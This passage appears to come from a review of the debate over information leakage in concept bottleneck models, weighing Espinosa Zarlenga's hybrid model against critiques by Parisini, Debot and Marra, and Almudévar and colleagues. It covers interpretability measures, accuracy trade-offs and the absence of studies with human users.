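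Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the usual objection to leakage, that it makes a model uninterpretable, cannot be tested until those who raise it say how they measure interpretability. His hybrid model does well on common measures, such as concept accuracy, response to corrections and the label predictor's weights.

The weights are weaker evidence than they seem. Concept values lie between 0 and 1, but the unnamed values have no limits. A weight of 2 on a concept that is present adds 2 to a species' score, while a weight of 0.1 on an unnamed value of 50 adds 5. Even with small weights, the 500 unnamed values could also add up to more than the top five concepts combined. The overlap shows that both models rank the concepts similarly, but not how much a prediction depends on them.

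Good responses to corrections are also limited evidence about leakage. Parisini and colleagues pointed out that a leaky model can respond well too. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares how models react to right and wrong concept values, and it treats these reactions as a sign of responsiveness, not a direct measure of leakage. When a model trained with L_int responds well to corrections, that is partly because it was trained to do so.

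Researchers can test Parisini and colleagues' own definition, which requires that people can trace a model's output to the values of meaningful concepts. The hybrid model fails this test whenever two images with the same concept values get different labels because of their unnamed values. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score could measure how often the unnamed values determine the answer, but Espinosa Zarlenga does not report it. The dispute is therefore partly about which definition to use, because he measures whether a model uses its concepts sensibly, while Parisini and colleagues ask whether it uses anything else.

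They worry that a clinician cannot supervise decisions that rest on hidden information, as in the cancer treatment example, even if corrections usually help. They add that there is still no general method for interpreting unnamed concepts and including them safely in high-risk uses. Espinosa Zarlenga still prefers a partial explanation to a much less accurate model. But he accepts that leakage may cause problems on unfamiliar data or let a model exploit misleading correlations, and he doesn't try to disprove those risks.

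Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower label accuracy doesn't count against a model without leakage. They read it as a sign that the model relies less on information outside the concepts, because models with and without hidden information predicted the concepts about equally well in their experiments. The loss in accuracy varied greatly. Their strictest model scored 73.5% on the birds, compared with 77.6% for a standard CBM. On MPI3D, a set of computer-controlled images, it scored only 24.9%, compared with 99.9% for the standard CBM, a loss few users would accept however clear the explanation.

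The two positions agree more on design than on terminology. Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding an unnamed variable for the missing information while keeping each named value limited to its own concept. Such a model could have residual sufficiency, and a user could at least see which part is unnamed.

Neither side has tested its claims about people. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments cover accuracy, concept predictions, weights and simulated corrections, mostly on images of birds and other animals. Parisini et al. and Almudévar et al. measure what information the concept values contain and how models respond to simulated corrections. None of these studies involved clinicians or other users supervising a model, so they don't show whether hidden information makes people miss more of the model's mistakes.
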